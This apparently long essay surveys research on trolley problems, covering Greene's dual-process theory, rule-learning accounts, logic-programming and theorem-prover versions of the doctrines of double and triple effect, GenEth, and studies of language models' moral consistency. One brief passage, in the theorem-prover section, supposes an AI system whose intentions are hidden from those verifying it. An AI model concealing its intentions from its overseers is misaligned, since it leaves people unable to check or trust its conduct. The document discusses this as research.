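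A second experiment compared harms that were means with harms that were side effects. In one story, the agent has to push a man off a narrow footbridge to get past him to a switch. In another, he runs for the switch and knocks the man off as a side effect. The push got an average rating of 4.98 and the collision 6.25. In one looping case the man's body stops the trolley, and in another a heavy weight behind him does; both averaged about 5.9. In this experiment, personal force lowered ratings only when the agent used it as part of his plan.

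The equal ratings for the looping cases cast doubt on the 16-point difference in Hauser's survey. Greene and colleagues point out that Ned's story, unlike Oscar's, called the man himself a heavy object, so the wording may have caused the difference. But when they reanalysed 19 of Cushman's earlier stories, harming someone as a means lowered ratings on a seven-point scale by 0.67 points even without personal force, and by 1.61 points with it.

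Kamm's case of the driver who topples a man by pressing a button is a natural reply to Greene, because the driver uses no personal force and toppling the man still seems wrong to Kamm. According to Human Journey's *Moral Tribes*, a summary of Greene's 2013 book of that name, 31 per cent of people accepted the push in Footbridge, about 60 per cent accepted the trap door and 87 per cent accepted turning the trolley in the Bystander Case. Removing personal force therefore closes only about half the gap. Kamm is right that something else matters, though most of these people would apparently disagree with her about the button.

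In *Solving the Trolley Problem*, Greene (2016) admits that his two factors don't explain everything. For example, they don't explain why people accept Loop more readily than the trap door case, since in both the agent uses a man's body without personal force.

Berker worries that people who expected the plan to turn out worse in real life gave it lower ratings, so they may have been judging a riskier act than the one described. This is a fair worry, but the averages above are already adjusted for those expectations. He also asks what people would say if the agent forced the man off the bridge with a knife, or tricked him into stepping backwards. If they condemned these acts as strongly as the push, personal force would look much less important.

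The collision story is a bigger problem for Kamm than the trap door. Running to the switch is a mere means of saving the five, and it kills the man directly, so the PPH seems to forbid it, yet 81 per cent of people accepted it. They may have excused the agent because he was in a hurry, but the result is still some evidence against her claim that a mere means may not directly cause a death.

### A monitor that misses side effects

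Hardly anyone thinks that personal force matters morally. Greene remarks that if a friend phoned from beside the tracks to ask what to do, you would not ask whether he had to push the man or could use a switch. But many philosophers do think it matters whether a harm is a means, so Greene needs a separate argument against the doctrine of double effect (DDE).

*Moral Tribes* offers one explanation of the intuitions, which *Joshua Greene's Modular Myopia Hypothesis* (2014) sets out in detail. Greene borrows from Mikhail the idea that people represent an act as a branching plan. The trunk runs from a bodily movement to the agent's goal, through every event needed to reach it. Side effects are on branches. Greene suggests that the brain has an automatic monitor for violence, which checks the trunk and ignores the branches because an act has countless side effects and checking them all would take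 too much effort.

This would produce roughly the pattern the DDE describes. In Footbridge, the violent push and the collision are on the trunk, so the monitor sounds an alarm. In the Bystander Case, the man's death is on a branch, so no alarm sounds and people just compare one death with five.

The hypothesis can also account for the DTE. In Loop, Greene puts the collision with the man on a secondary branch, even though the five would die without the collision. He argues that turning the trolley away from the five makes sense as a goal-directed act whatever happens next. Kamm defends the DTE in almost the same way, saying that turning the trolley has a point independent of hitting anyone. Her extra push has no such point, so the collision it causes would belong on a trunk, which can explain why giving the push seems worse.

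Liao found it implausible that anyone would aim merely to stop the trolley from hitting the five from the front. This objection does less damage to Greene, because he only has to show that people's minds divide up the case this way, not that it is sensible to do so. If they do, the DTE may accurately describe a blind spot. But he needs evidence for this apart from the verdicts on Loop, or he too will have divided up the case to fit the verdicts.

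Some of the evidence for a violence monitor comes from experiments in which Cushman, Wendy Mendes and colleagues asked people to hit someone's leg with a fake but realistic hammer, or to smash a fake baby's head against a table. People reacted strongly when they did these things themselves, even though they knew nobody would be hurt, but not when they watched someone else do them. *Joshua Greene's Modular Myopia Hypothesis* questions whether this tests the evolutionary story, since Greene may have picked results that suited it. The experiments also don't show that the monitor ignores side effects. People reacted badly even to firing a fake gun, which involves no personal force.

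Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't settle which verdicts to give up. If a smoke alarm covers only half a house, its silence isn't evidence about the other half, but you should still take it seriously when it rings. Similarly, if our monitor overlooks side effects, we have reason to distrust our calm about killing the man on the side track. Someone could conclude, as Thomson did in 2008 for other reasons, that the bystander must not turn the trolley. Greene would answer that we accept turning it because we have weighed the deaths, not because no alarm went off, but then he needs a reason to trust the weighing more than the alarm.

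### What the brain scans add

Berker argues that neuroscience cannot supply that reason. He first rejects three simple arguments against nonconsequentialist verdicts. Showing that emotions produce a verdict isn't enough to discredit it, because emotions may be a good guide to what matters. Pointing to evolution isn't enough either, because evolution presumably shaped our concern for good outcomes as well. Greene also can't simply compare nonconsequentialist verdicts to errors about probability, because we know the right answer about Linda the bank teller but have no agreed answer to Footbridge to check people's verdicts against.

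Berker thinks Greene's best argument is that nonconsequentialist verdicts respond to features that don't matter morally, such as how close the agent is to his victim. But this argument would be just as good if no emotions were involved, or if a single process produced all our verdicts, because it needs only a description of the features people respond to and a judgment that those features are irrelevant. That judgment is a moral intuition, which brain scans can't supply. A nonconsequentialist can argue in the same way that the weighing process ignores something important, such as the fact that the people whose lives it adds up are separate individuals.

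Berker grants that neuroscience can give us hints. If a brain region that distinguishes intended from accidental acts was also active in certain trolley cases, we might look for that distinction in those cases. He compares this to a friend's suggestion about which theorem to use in a proof, which may be very helpful but is not part of the proof.

This is a strong objection to relying on brain scans, but a much weaker one to relying on experiments like the one with the pole. Only an experiment could have shown that personal force lowers ratings by about a point, and Berker agrees that it makes no moral difference whether someone kills with bare hands or from a distance. Together, these two claims are a good reason to discount part of the public's opposition to the push. They don't directly discredit the PPH, because it doesn't mention personal force. Kamm allows an agent to push the turntable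 by hand but forbids him to topple a man by machine.

Sinhababu (2013) tries to debunk the DDE without assuming that its distinction is irrelevant. He proposes that people accept the doctrine because they picture intended effects more vividly than merely foreseen ones, and that judgments that depend on this difference are unreliable. This form of argument is more promising because we can check whether vividness misleads people on questions whose answers we know. But we might picture intended harms more vividly because they deserve more attention.

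### Learning a rule from examples

Greene's argument is much weaker if people acquired the distinction by reasoning well, as the philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks they did. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues explain moral distinctions by the size principle, which psychologists also use to explain how people learn words. Under this principle, if several hypotheses fit the evidence and one is contained in another, the smallest is the most probable.

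May (2023) illustrates it with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*. A friend picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it twelve times, never getting more than five. Any of the dice could produce this result, but it is about 460 times as likely with six sides as with ten ((10/6)^12).

Moral rules can work the same way. Suppose there are five kinds of harmful act and five kinds of failure to prevent the same harms. A narrow rule forbids only the acts, while a wide rule forbids all ten. A child hears about four violations, picked at random, and all four are acts. This would be certain under the narrow rule, but would have only a (1/2)^4 = 1/16 chance of happening under the wide one. A child who began with no preference between the rules should now be about 94 per cent (16/17) confident that the rule is narrow. Nichols gives a similar explanation for the DDE, since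 the harms people intend are a subset of the harms they knowingly cause.

*Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments in which Nichols and his colleagues taught people unfamiliar rules by giving them examples of violations. When every example was about someone who caused an outcome, people applied the rule to new cases of causing it, but not to cases of failing to prevent it. They extended the rule to failures to prevent the outcome only if the examples included some.

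Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that people inferred a rule against acts alone from a single example. In the calculation above, one example should raise a child's confidence only from 50 to 67 per cent, so people must already expect rules to be narrow. That expectation could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn it, because most of the rules they have met before were about acts.

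The learning account has another advantage over Greene's early theory. In *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, Nichols and Mallon (2006) found a contrast like the one between the Bystander and Footbridge Cases in stories designed to arouse very little emotion. We would expect this if people apply rules.

May thinks Nichols's account protects ordinary moral distinctions from some debunking arguments, because it traces them to the kind of reasoning people use on other subjects rather than to a rigid emotional reaction. But children use this reasoning to work out which rule their elders follow, and that rule may be a bad one. A child who hears only that men may vote could infer by the size principle that women may not. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, conclude that people can acquire rules limited to one group without any tribal bias. So the fact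 that people learned a rule rationally does little to justify it.

The size principle could even lead a child to treat personal force as morally relevant, which no one defends. Most of the violence that adults forbid small children is hitting and pushing, so a careful learner might infer a rule against harming people by personal force. To find out whether the rule should be so narrow, she would have to ask what it is for. *Learning social rules* recommends this test and suggests that most nonconsequentialist rules would probably not pass it.

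### Intuition as a skill

Peter Railton defends intuitions differently in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014). He thinks emotional reactions often express what people have learned from long experience, much as an experienced driver senses trouble before she can say what is wrong. A reaction can therefore be fast and emotional but still competent. In one of his cases, the agent can stop the trolley by beckoning to a large man, who will step onto the track. Most of Railton's students rejected this, although the agent never touches the man. Railton suggests that we may be responding to what kind of person would beckon, and whether we could trust that person.

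This reply works best where experience gives people feedback. We find out which of our friends are dangerous, so our reactions to a man who would push a stranger off a bridge may well be informed. But we get no such feedback on our judgments about a looping track. A reaction could also be a good guide to the agent's character without showing that his act is wrong. By 2016 Greene had moved some way towards Railton, and favoured a theory by Cushman and Molly Crockett that types of action come to feel bad because of their past results. He concludes that these feelings are generally sensible but sometimes badly wrong.

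The dispute remains unresolved as of 2026. In *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, Dale and Gawronski (2022) argue that newer research on moral dilemmas undermines both Greene's dual-process theory and the ethical conclusions he draws from it. In *Greene’s dual-process moral psychology and the modularity of mind*, Bammel objects that the theory requires the mind to consist of separate modules, which many cognitive scientists now doubt.

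For the PPH, the most useful test would be Foot's Gas Case. The patient's death is a side effect and involves no personal force, so if Greene is right, people will accept making the gas about as readily as turning the trolley. Kamm thinks making the gas is wrong. If most people agree with her, Greene's theory leaves out something they care about, and he can't yet debunk their intuition. If they don't, she loses the verdict on which she built her principle.

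## Computer programs built on trolley doctrines or taught rules from cases

In the 2000s and 2010s, researchers in machine ethics, who try to build moral rules into computer systems, wrote programs that apply the DDE and the DTE. A philosopher can say that the bystander turns the trolley because it will hit a man but not in order to hit him, and leave readers to apply the distinction to the next case, but a programmer has to define it in terms a computer can check. Other researchers wrote programs to derive a rule from experts' verdicts. These systems are small and now mainly of historical interest, but in each of them one can identify the line or number that produces a verdict.

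### Loop and Footbridge as logic programs

In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and if-then rules, and the computer derives what follows from them. In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, Pereira and Saptawijaya (2009) wrote such programs for six trolley cases. Each program lists the available acts, such as watching or throwing the switch, and derives an "ending" for each. It discards any act whose ending counts as an intentional killing, then selects the remaining act that results in the fewest deaths.

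In the Footbridge program, the ending comes from this rule:

`end(save_men,i_kill(N)) <- human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N)`

In words, if X is human, X stops the train and N people die, then the agent saves the men by an intentional killing (`i_kill`). If X is a rock, the ending gets the label `ni_kill`, for no intentional killing. When there is both a man and a rock on the bridge, the program therefore selects shoving the rock. The first Loop program has two side tracks, with a man on one and a rock on the other, and uses almost the same rule. One further line then states the DDE:

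`intentional_killing <- end(save_men,i_kill(Y))`

This line rules out shoving the man in Footbridge and turning the trolley towards the man in Loop, because a human stops the trolley in both cases. In the Bystander Case, the programmers simply wrote `ni_kill` into the ending.

For the DTE they wrote a new version of Loop. Either a man is already standing on the side track, or the track is empty and the agent can shove a man onto it after throwing the switch. The first ending has the label `standing_hitting` and the second `placing_hitting`. The line for the DTE is:

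`intentional_killing <- end(save_men,placing_hitting)`

It doesn't mention a man who is already on the track, so the program permits turning the trolley onto him. The table applies both lines, exactly as printed, to all these endings.

| Act | Label of its ending | DDE line | DTE line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoving the man in Footbridge | `i_kill` | Rules it out | Lets it through |
| Turning the trolley towards the man in the first Loop program | `i_kill` | Rules it out | Lets it through |
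| Turning it onto a man already on the track in the new Loop program | `standing_hitting` | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| Shoving a man onto the empty track in the new Loop program | `placing_hitting` | Lets it through | Rules it out |

Pereira and Saptawijaya used the DDE line only with the first two endings and the DTE line only with the last two. They say that the DTE also forbids the shove in Footbridge, but their DTE line would not rule it out unless someone relabelled that ending. So the doctrines differ over Loop partly because of the two lines and partly because of the labels, which the programmers chose separately for each.

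The labels also don't quite match Kamm's distinction. The DTE line separates a man who is already on the track from one the agent puts there. In Kamm's Extra Push Case the man is already there, yet she thinks giving the trolley the extra push would involve intending to hit him. A programmer who wanted that verdict would have to add another label.

Pereira and Saptawijaya call a decision appropriate if it matches the majority's, and they say most people judge it impermissible to turn the trolley in Loop. But a small majority in Hauser's survey judged it permissible, so by this standard the DTE program is the one that gets Loop right.

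A later paper by the same researchers, *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, replaces the labels with a test that the program can run. A harm counts as a means if the agent would have failed to achieve the goal had the harm not occurred. Following a procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the program infers the background facts from what happened, changes one event and works out the consequences again. This is an improvement because the programmer no longer supplies the answer for each case.

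The programmer still has to choose which event to call the harm, because the program doesn't determine this. In Footbridge, she could choose the trolley's hitting the man. The five would die without the collision, so the harm is a means and the push is forbidden. If she chooses his death instead, the harm is a side effect, because his body would have stopped the trolley even if he had somehow survived. This is Foot's problem of closeness again.

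### Deleting the victim

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, used a theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof that an act meets stated conditions. They required that the act not be forbidden, that its net benefit exceed a threshold, that the agent intend some good effect and no bad one, and that no bad effect be a means to a good one. (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia wrote a separate logic program for the DDE, based on a model of causation.)

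The prover decides whether a harm is a means by deleting every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harm, then checking whether the good effect still follows. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried this on two scenarios in which a trolley is heading for two people. The agent can switch it towards a third person in one scenario, and push the third person in front of it in the other. They scored each death as −1 and set the threshold at 0.5. Without the third person, the switch still saves the two, but the push doesn't, since nothing is left to stop the trolley. The first three conditions hold in both scenarios, so the scenarios differ only on the fourth.

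Thomson had already considered much the same test, in which the one person vanishes. Putting it into a program makes its implications easy to check. In Foot's Gas Case, if the patient in the next room is deleted, the gas still cures the five, so by this test his death is a side effect. The program would then permit making the gas, unless the programmer had already listed it as forbidden and so supplied the verdict herself.

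Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition of a means "far from perfect" and give an example of how it can go wrong. If someone hits a window with a bat, the test deletes both the bat and the window, so there is no window left to break.

They also say that their formalization covers the DTE, which they describe as permitting harm used as a means if the agent doesn't explicitly intend it. They did not simulate Loop. Their fourth condition would forbid turning the trolley there, because without the man the trolley would come round and hit the others. The obvious way to permit the turn is to drop the fourth condition and rely on the third, about intentions. But the simulated agent who pushes the man also meets the third condition. The programmers gave him a duty to save the two people and derived his intentions from that duty, so he intends only that the two survive, and without the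 fourth condition the program would permit the push.

Permitting the turn in Loop while forbidding the push would require a rule for when an agent who relies on a collision also intends it. Kamm, Liao and Otsuka disagree about when that is the case. The publication list of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's laboratory (RAIR Lab 2022) includes a further attempt, *Toward Automating the Doctrine of Triple Effect*, a seven-page paper they wrote with Matthew Peveler for a 2018 robot ethics conference.

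In one of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's examples, two self-driving systems each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill this one, so only the other system's act complies with their version of the doctrine of double effect. Kamm and Thomson would object that the act is permissible in both cases, whatever the motive. Applying this version also requires knowing what a system intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that nobody can verify a system whose intentions are hidden, and that asking it what it intends means relying on its honesty.

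### GenEth

Unlike these programmers, who all started from a doctrine, Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, started from verdicts. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson 2014) describes a program that uses inductive logic programming, in which the computer receives positive and negative examples of a relation and searches for if-then rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. In GenEth the relation is "is ethically preferable to".

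An ethicist describes each act by its morally relevant features and scores each feature with a whole number for the degree to which it is present or absent. Each feature has a corresponding duty to maximise or minimise it. The program subtracts the worse act's scores from the better act's to get a positive example, and reverses the signs of the differences to get a negative one.

In the Andersons' main illustration, a car's automatic control must either take over from the driver or leave the driver in charge. The five features are preventing a collision, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. The last column gives the differences in that order.

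| Situation | Better act | Better act's scores minus worse act's |
|---|---|---|
| Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in charge | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| Driver drifts in and out of the lane on a clear road | Take over | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Leave the driver in charge | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| Driver starts to brake for a bale of hay, with a vehicle close behind | Take over | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
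| Driver greatly exceeds the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take over | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| Driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | Take over | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

The search begins with a rule so loose that it prefers every act to every other. The program raises the minimum difference required on each feature until the rule no longer covers any negative example. If this excludes a positive example, the program adds an alternative clause and repeats the process. The first case alone produces one clause, which says that an act is preferable unless it does much worse on autonomy. The second case forces a second clause. After all six, an act is preferable to another if any of these conditions holds:

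- It does better at staying in lane, by at least 1.
- It does better at preventing a collision, by at least 1.
- It does better at preventing imminent harm, by at least 1.
- It does better at keeping to the speed limit, by at least 1, and is at most 1 worse at preventing imminent harm.
- It is at most 1 worse on each of lane-keeping, autonomy, the speed limit and imminent harm.

The fourth clause is the most interesting because it lets the car stop ordinary speeding but not speeding to a hospital. But the program needed five clauses to cover six verdicts, so its rules are hardly shorter than a list of the verdicts.

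One can also easily find a case that the rule handles badly. Suppose the car can avoid hitting someone only by leaving its lane. The third clause makes swerving preferable, but the first makes it preferable to stay in lane and hit the person. The rule ranks each act above the other because none of the six cases set lane-keeping against safety. The Andersons say that the rule comes from relatively few cases and that more would refine it. A seventh verdict would no doubt fix this problem, but a new clause fixes a trolley principle in the same way, and only until someone finds another counterexample.

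To evaluate GenEth, the Andersons asked five ethicists 28 questions from four domains: driving, reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering treatment, and search and rescue. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers (88 per cent), and a majority agreed with it on every question. But 60 per cent of the questions were cases from which the program had learned its rules, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that ethicist, the figure is 95 of 112 (85 per cent).

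That is still a fairly good result, but the overall figure combines old cases with new ones, and only the new ones are a real test. The Andersons think they could improve the score by rewording the questions to bring out the relevant features. This might remove misunderstandings, but it would also steer the ethicists towards the description the program already uses.

### Who chooses the features?

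GenEth begins with no features, and the ethicist supplies them case by case. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program detects the contradiction. The Andersons reason that if both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ, so the ethicist should add a feature or widen the range of an existing one. As long as she stands by her verdicts, she can always restore the fit this way. Kamm could enter her verdict on the tree trolley, add a feature for the number of redirections, and get a rule that fits.

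The scores can contain the answer too. GenEth learned its exception for the hospital trip because the ethicist had scored letting the driver speed as preventing imminent harm. Some other scores are strange. Leaving the driver in charge gets −2 for imminent harm when there is a bale of hay ahead, but only −1 when the car is about to run into a person. Anyone can see and object to these scores, which is a clear advantage over a philosopher's unstated sense of how serious a harm is, but the program can't correct a bad score.

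A program's answers also depend on the form its rules can take. Anderson, Anderson and Armen trained an earlier system, MedEthEx, on four cases of a dilemma with 18 possible combinations of three duties, and it produced a principle that covered the other 14. The four verdicts alone would leave 2^14 = 16,384 ways of labelling those 14 combinations, so most of the answers must have come from how the researchers set up the duties and the rules. It is reasonable to assume, for example, that benefiting a patient counts in favour of an act, but this is a moral assumption that the training cases did not supply.

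Suppose an ethicist gave GenEth the Bystander and Footbridge Cases with the number of deaths as the only feature. The two cases would have the same scores but opposite verdicts, so she would have to add another feature. Greene might suggest personal force, a defender of the DDE might suggest whether the harm is a means, and Kamm might suggest whether a mere means causes the death. Each of these features is absent in Bystander and present in Footbridge, so the program would find a rule that fits both verdicts whichever she picked.

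She could do better by settling all three rules before testing them on cases where they give different verdicts. The trap-door version of Footbridge separates Greene's rule from the other two, because the agent uses the man's body without personal force. The Gas Case separates Kamm's rule from the others, because the patient's death is not a means to anything. The Andersons think machines should not make decisions that ethicists disagree about. That restriction would rule out using Loop to choose among the rules, and perhaps many of the verdicts behind Kamm's finer clauses.

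## Language models that derive principles from moral judgments

GenEth could use only features that an ethicist had given it. A large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, can itself propose hundreds of features in plain English. Researchers have used such models to turn collections of human judgments into written principles. The models also produce their own verdicts and reasons, so researchers can check whether the verdicts and reasons agree with one another.

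### Verdicts without principles

Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues released in 2021, learned from verdicts alone. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) puts its training data at 1.7 million crowdsourced ethical judgments. When a user describes an act, Delphi returns a verdict but no rule, and nobody can find a rule by inspecting the billions of numbers that make up the network.

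Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, relay Talat and colleagues' criticism that Delphi's makers wanted a system for normative ethics (what people should do) but trained it on descriptive ethics (what people think).

Liu and colleagues also doubt that this kind of training carries over to unfamiliar cases. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to sort situations by the moral value at stake. One category, disrespect for authority, included both kicking a child out of his own birthday party and not telling one's mother that one smokes weed, though nothing in the wording connects the two. Raising the number of training examples from 1,000 to 210,000 didn't improve accuracy on new situations in one dataset and barely improved it in another. BERT is tiny by today's standards, so this is weak evidence about current models.

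They then trained a larger model, Mistral-7B, to write a rule of thumb before giving its verdict, and scored how closely the wording of its verdicts matched that of people's verdicts. The score doubled on one collection, from 0.23 to 0.46, but fell slightly on the other, from 0.07 to 0.06. Stating a principle first therefore doesn't reliably improve verdicts.

### Running a constitution backwards

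Companies that train chatbots often collect pairwise preferences, in which an annotator picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. In Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a model judges responses by a written list of principles called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse the process by searching for a constitution of at most *n* principles that lets a model reproduce as many of the annotators' choices as possible. Most of these choices concern the general quality of an answer rather than a moral case, though one dataset, PRISM, covers controversial and value-laden topics.

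The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads one pair of responses and the annotator's choice, and writes several principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A second program converts each principle into a list of numbers, so that principles with similar meanings end up close together, and groups the near-duplicates.
3. The procedure keeps one principle at random from each group.
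4. For every remaining principle and every pair, the language model records whether the principle favours the first response, favours the second or doesn't apply. The researchers compare these answers with the annotators' choices.
5. They drop principles that don't help and those that apply to fewer than 10 per cent of pairs. They rank the rest by correct answers minus incorrect ones and keep the top few, usually five.

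Finally, a model judges the pairs with the constitution in its prompt. The table shows how often it then agreed with the original choices.

| Preferences | With a constitution | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tastes, such as cats over dogs | 87% | 38% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite answers | 92% | 100% |
| The same choices reversed | 84% | 0% |
| People's choices between chatbot answers | 68% | 73% |
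| The same choices reversed | 66% | 27% |

For the last two rows, the researchers wrote the constitution from 65 pairs and tested it on 65 new ones. The reversed choices are the harder test, because a model that already shares the annotators' preferences can reproduce their original choices without the constitution.

A few sentences raised the score from 27 to 66 per cent, which is a large gain, but simply reversing the unaided model's answers gave 72 per cent without any principles. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary principles may bring out an "opposite persona", which also changes the model's answers on pairs that the principles don't cover. If so, part of the score comes from the list's general effect on the model and not from what the principles mean. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model, reached only 39 per cent with the same constitutions.

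### Different principles, same score

Findeis and colleagues warn that a constitution that performs well is rarely the only one that does, and that its success doesn't show that the annotators followed it. One would expect this, since over a million rules fitted the same twelve verdicts in the earlier count.

In an example from *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) ran the procedure on PRISM with two different models and got constitutions that were right on 65.7 and 66.0 per cent of new pairs. The first favoured responses that express understanding of the user's concern or consider the user's relationships. The second favoured responses that invite the user to elaborate, give practical advice about cash flow, or avoid "mentioning previous recipe failures".

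The principle about recipes looks ad hoc, and so do many others. In one run on another dataset, half of the 30 principles in the constitution applied to no more than about two of the 520 training pairs. At least half were never wrong on the training pairs they applied to. On average, the principles were right 88 per cent of the time on the training pairs and 59 per cent on new ones.

Luck alone can produce principles like these. Suppose a model proposes 400 principles that have nothing to do with the annotators' reasons, and each applies to five pairs. On average, 400/2^5 = 12.5 of them will be right on all five. The 10 per cent threshold in the original procedure guards against the worst of this problem, but it also excludes any sound principle about a rare kind of case.

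A list of principles also doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. Clifford and colleagues compared two ways of applying the same list. Either a language model read the whole list and decided, or the response favoured by more principles won. The two methods agreed on only 73 per cent of new pairs. When two different models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which response it favoured 72 per cent of the time. Even the same model gave the same answer on two runs only about 80 per cent of the time.

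They also prove a result that may bear on trolley principles, which they don't discuss. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of questions. To reproduce a majority vote among *d* principles, it needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints, which is 16,384 for 29 principles. But 59 endpoints are enough if the principles have a fixed order of priority. If people judge trolley cases by weighing many small considerations, a philosopher who describes their verdicts as a rule with exceptions may need an enormous number of exceptions, even though the weighing itself is simple.

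### Adding exceptions and testing them

Clifford and colleagues also tried to improve the principles. Their version, ICAI+, rejects weak candidates early. It then shows a model some pairs on which a middling principle succeeded and some on which it failed, and has the model rewrite the principle. Many of the rewritten principles include exceptions, such as one that favours concrete details about features "except when the prompt requests brevity".

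Trolley principles got their clauses in much the same way, but the researchers could test the new clauses on pairs that hadn't prompted them. Rewritten principles predicted people's choices significantly better than principles that had only passed the filter. With majority voting, accuracy on new pairs rose from 60.7 to 64.6 per cent, and the drop in accuracy from old pairs to new ones shrank from about nine points to under six. The gain is small, but it shows that a clause added in response to a counterexample need not be ad hoc.

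Clifford and colleagues mention two other successors. Movva and colleagues replace the language model's proposals with features that a separate network extracts from the text. Kingslin and colleagues assign personas to models and have them debate candidate principles.

### Do a model's verdicts agree with one another?

Language models increasingly supply judgments as well as principles, and a principle can capture a pattern only if the judgments contain one. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for a basic pattern. They gave five models pairs of short stories, each about a violation of a different moral value, such as loyalty or fairness, and had them choose the worse one. If a model ranks these violations, its choices should be transitive, meaning that if it treats A as worse than B and B as worse than C, it should treat A as worse than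 C.

Each of the five models chose between seven kinds of violation at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders, which gives 60 sets of choices. In 36 of them (60 per cent), a single ranking matched the option that the model was more likely to choose in every pair. Only eight sets fitted a ranking when the researchers required the model to choose the matching option with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

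Sixty per cent is far above chance. Seven kinds of violation make 21 pairs, so there are 2^21 = 2,097,152 possible patterns of choice, and only 7! = 5,040 of them follow a strict ranking. Choices made at random would follow one about 0.24 per cent of the time.

But the ranking may have little to do with morality. When Wasson and colleagues swapped the order of the two stories in each pair, either the ranking or the way the choices failed to fit one changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set from the model Grok, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad. A model that tended to choose whichever story came first could even produce a neat ranking if the pairs were arranged consistently, and swapping the order would reverse it. Professional philosophers are also sensitive to order, as the trolley experiments found, though usually less so.

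Pooling each model's choices hid the problem. Four of the five models then had tidy, nearly identical rankings, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, but these rankings matched none of the individual sets. A principle fitted to averaged verdicts, whether from people or machines, may therefore not describe any actual judge. However, the models answered without first reasoning step by step, and their answers might be more consistent if they did.

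Nokhiz and colleagues looked for contradictions within a single ethical school. They gave three fairly small open models three versions of each scenario, told them to answer as, say, a utilitarian, and translated the answers into logical formulas. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78 per cent, depending on the school and the scenario. Some versions slightly changed the moral question as well as the wording, so not every contradiction is necessarily a mistake.

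Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) cites a finding by Shaw and colleagues that incidental emotional details can shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases.

### Do the stated reasons match the verdicts?

A model can endorse a principle in the abstract and then depart from it in a particular case. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Nunes and colleagues, who call this "moral hypocrisy". A subtler mismatch occurs when a model gives the same verdict as people for different reasons.

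In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 short cases. For some cases, the people and models also had to pick the principles behind their verdict from a list of ten, including harm, honesty and gratitude. Three leading models matched the majority human verdict 88 or 89 per cent of the time.

To compare two judges' reasons, the researchers divided the number of principles both picked by the number either picked. On everyday cases, this score averaged 0.69 between two leading models, much higher than the 0.42 between two people. The average between a person and a model was 0.35, modestly lower than between two people, so much of the mismatch between people and models looks like ordinary human disagreement about which principle applies.

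Machidon and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. Hauser's survey suggested that the same is true of people.

Zhu and Lazar are more optimistic about models' grasp of moral reasons. They used a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had written scoring rubrics, lists of points that a good analysis should cover. Earlier researchers had scored models' essays against these rubrics, with disappointing results. When Zhu and Lazar had the models write rubrics instead, three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, the models' rubrics also contained 2.26 times as many unique points as the philosophers'.

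The models may have done well partly because the test was easy. Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, covered 86 per cent of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its essays scored far lower. Listing considerations seems to be easy for almost any language model. Deciding how much each consideration matters is harder, and most disputes about trolley cases are about how to weigh them.

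### Reflective equilibrium with a machine

Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, proposes that developers use reflective equilibrium, the philosophers' method. Its wide form also takes account of background theories, including psychological ones, so research on framing effects might be a reason to trust some verdict less. Brophy thinks Constitutional AI already resembles this method but works in only one direction. Training changes the model's answers to fit the constitution, but the answers don't lead to changes in the constitution.

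Critics of reflective equilibrium object that people could reach many different equilibria. Brophy replies that we can compare these as scientists compare theories, by their scope, simplicity, explanatory power and fit with the evidence. Those criteria would count against the principle about recipes. It is less clear how they would help us choose between the two PRISM constitutions as wholes, because the two are equally long and fit the evidence equally well.

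Using a language model for this also raises a problem of independence, which Brophy requires of the background theories. If one model proposes the principles, supplies the verdicts and judges whether they cohere, it can reach an equilibrium by changing whichever is easiest to change. If its verdicts depend on the order of the options, it can give a verdict that fits almost any principle. Models have also learned from discussions of the famous trolley cases, so their agreement with Thomson about the Bystander Case is hardly independent.

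Human verdicts may also be losing their independence from language models. Nokhiz and colleagues cite an experiment in which ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice on dilemmas like the trolley problem. The advice shifted users' judgments, and the users underestimated its influence.

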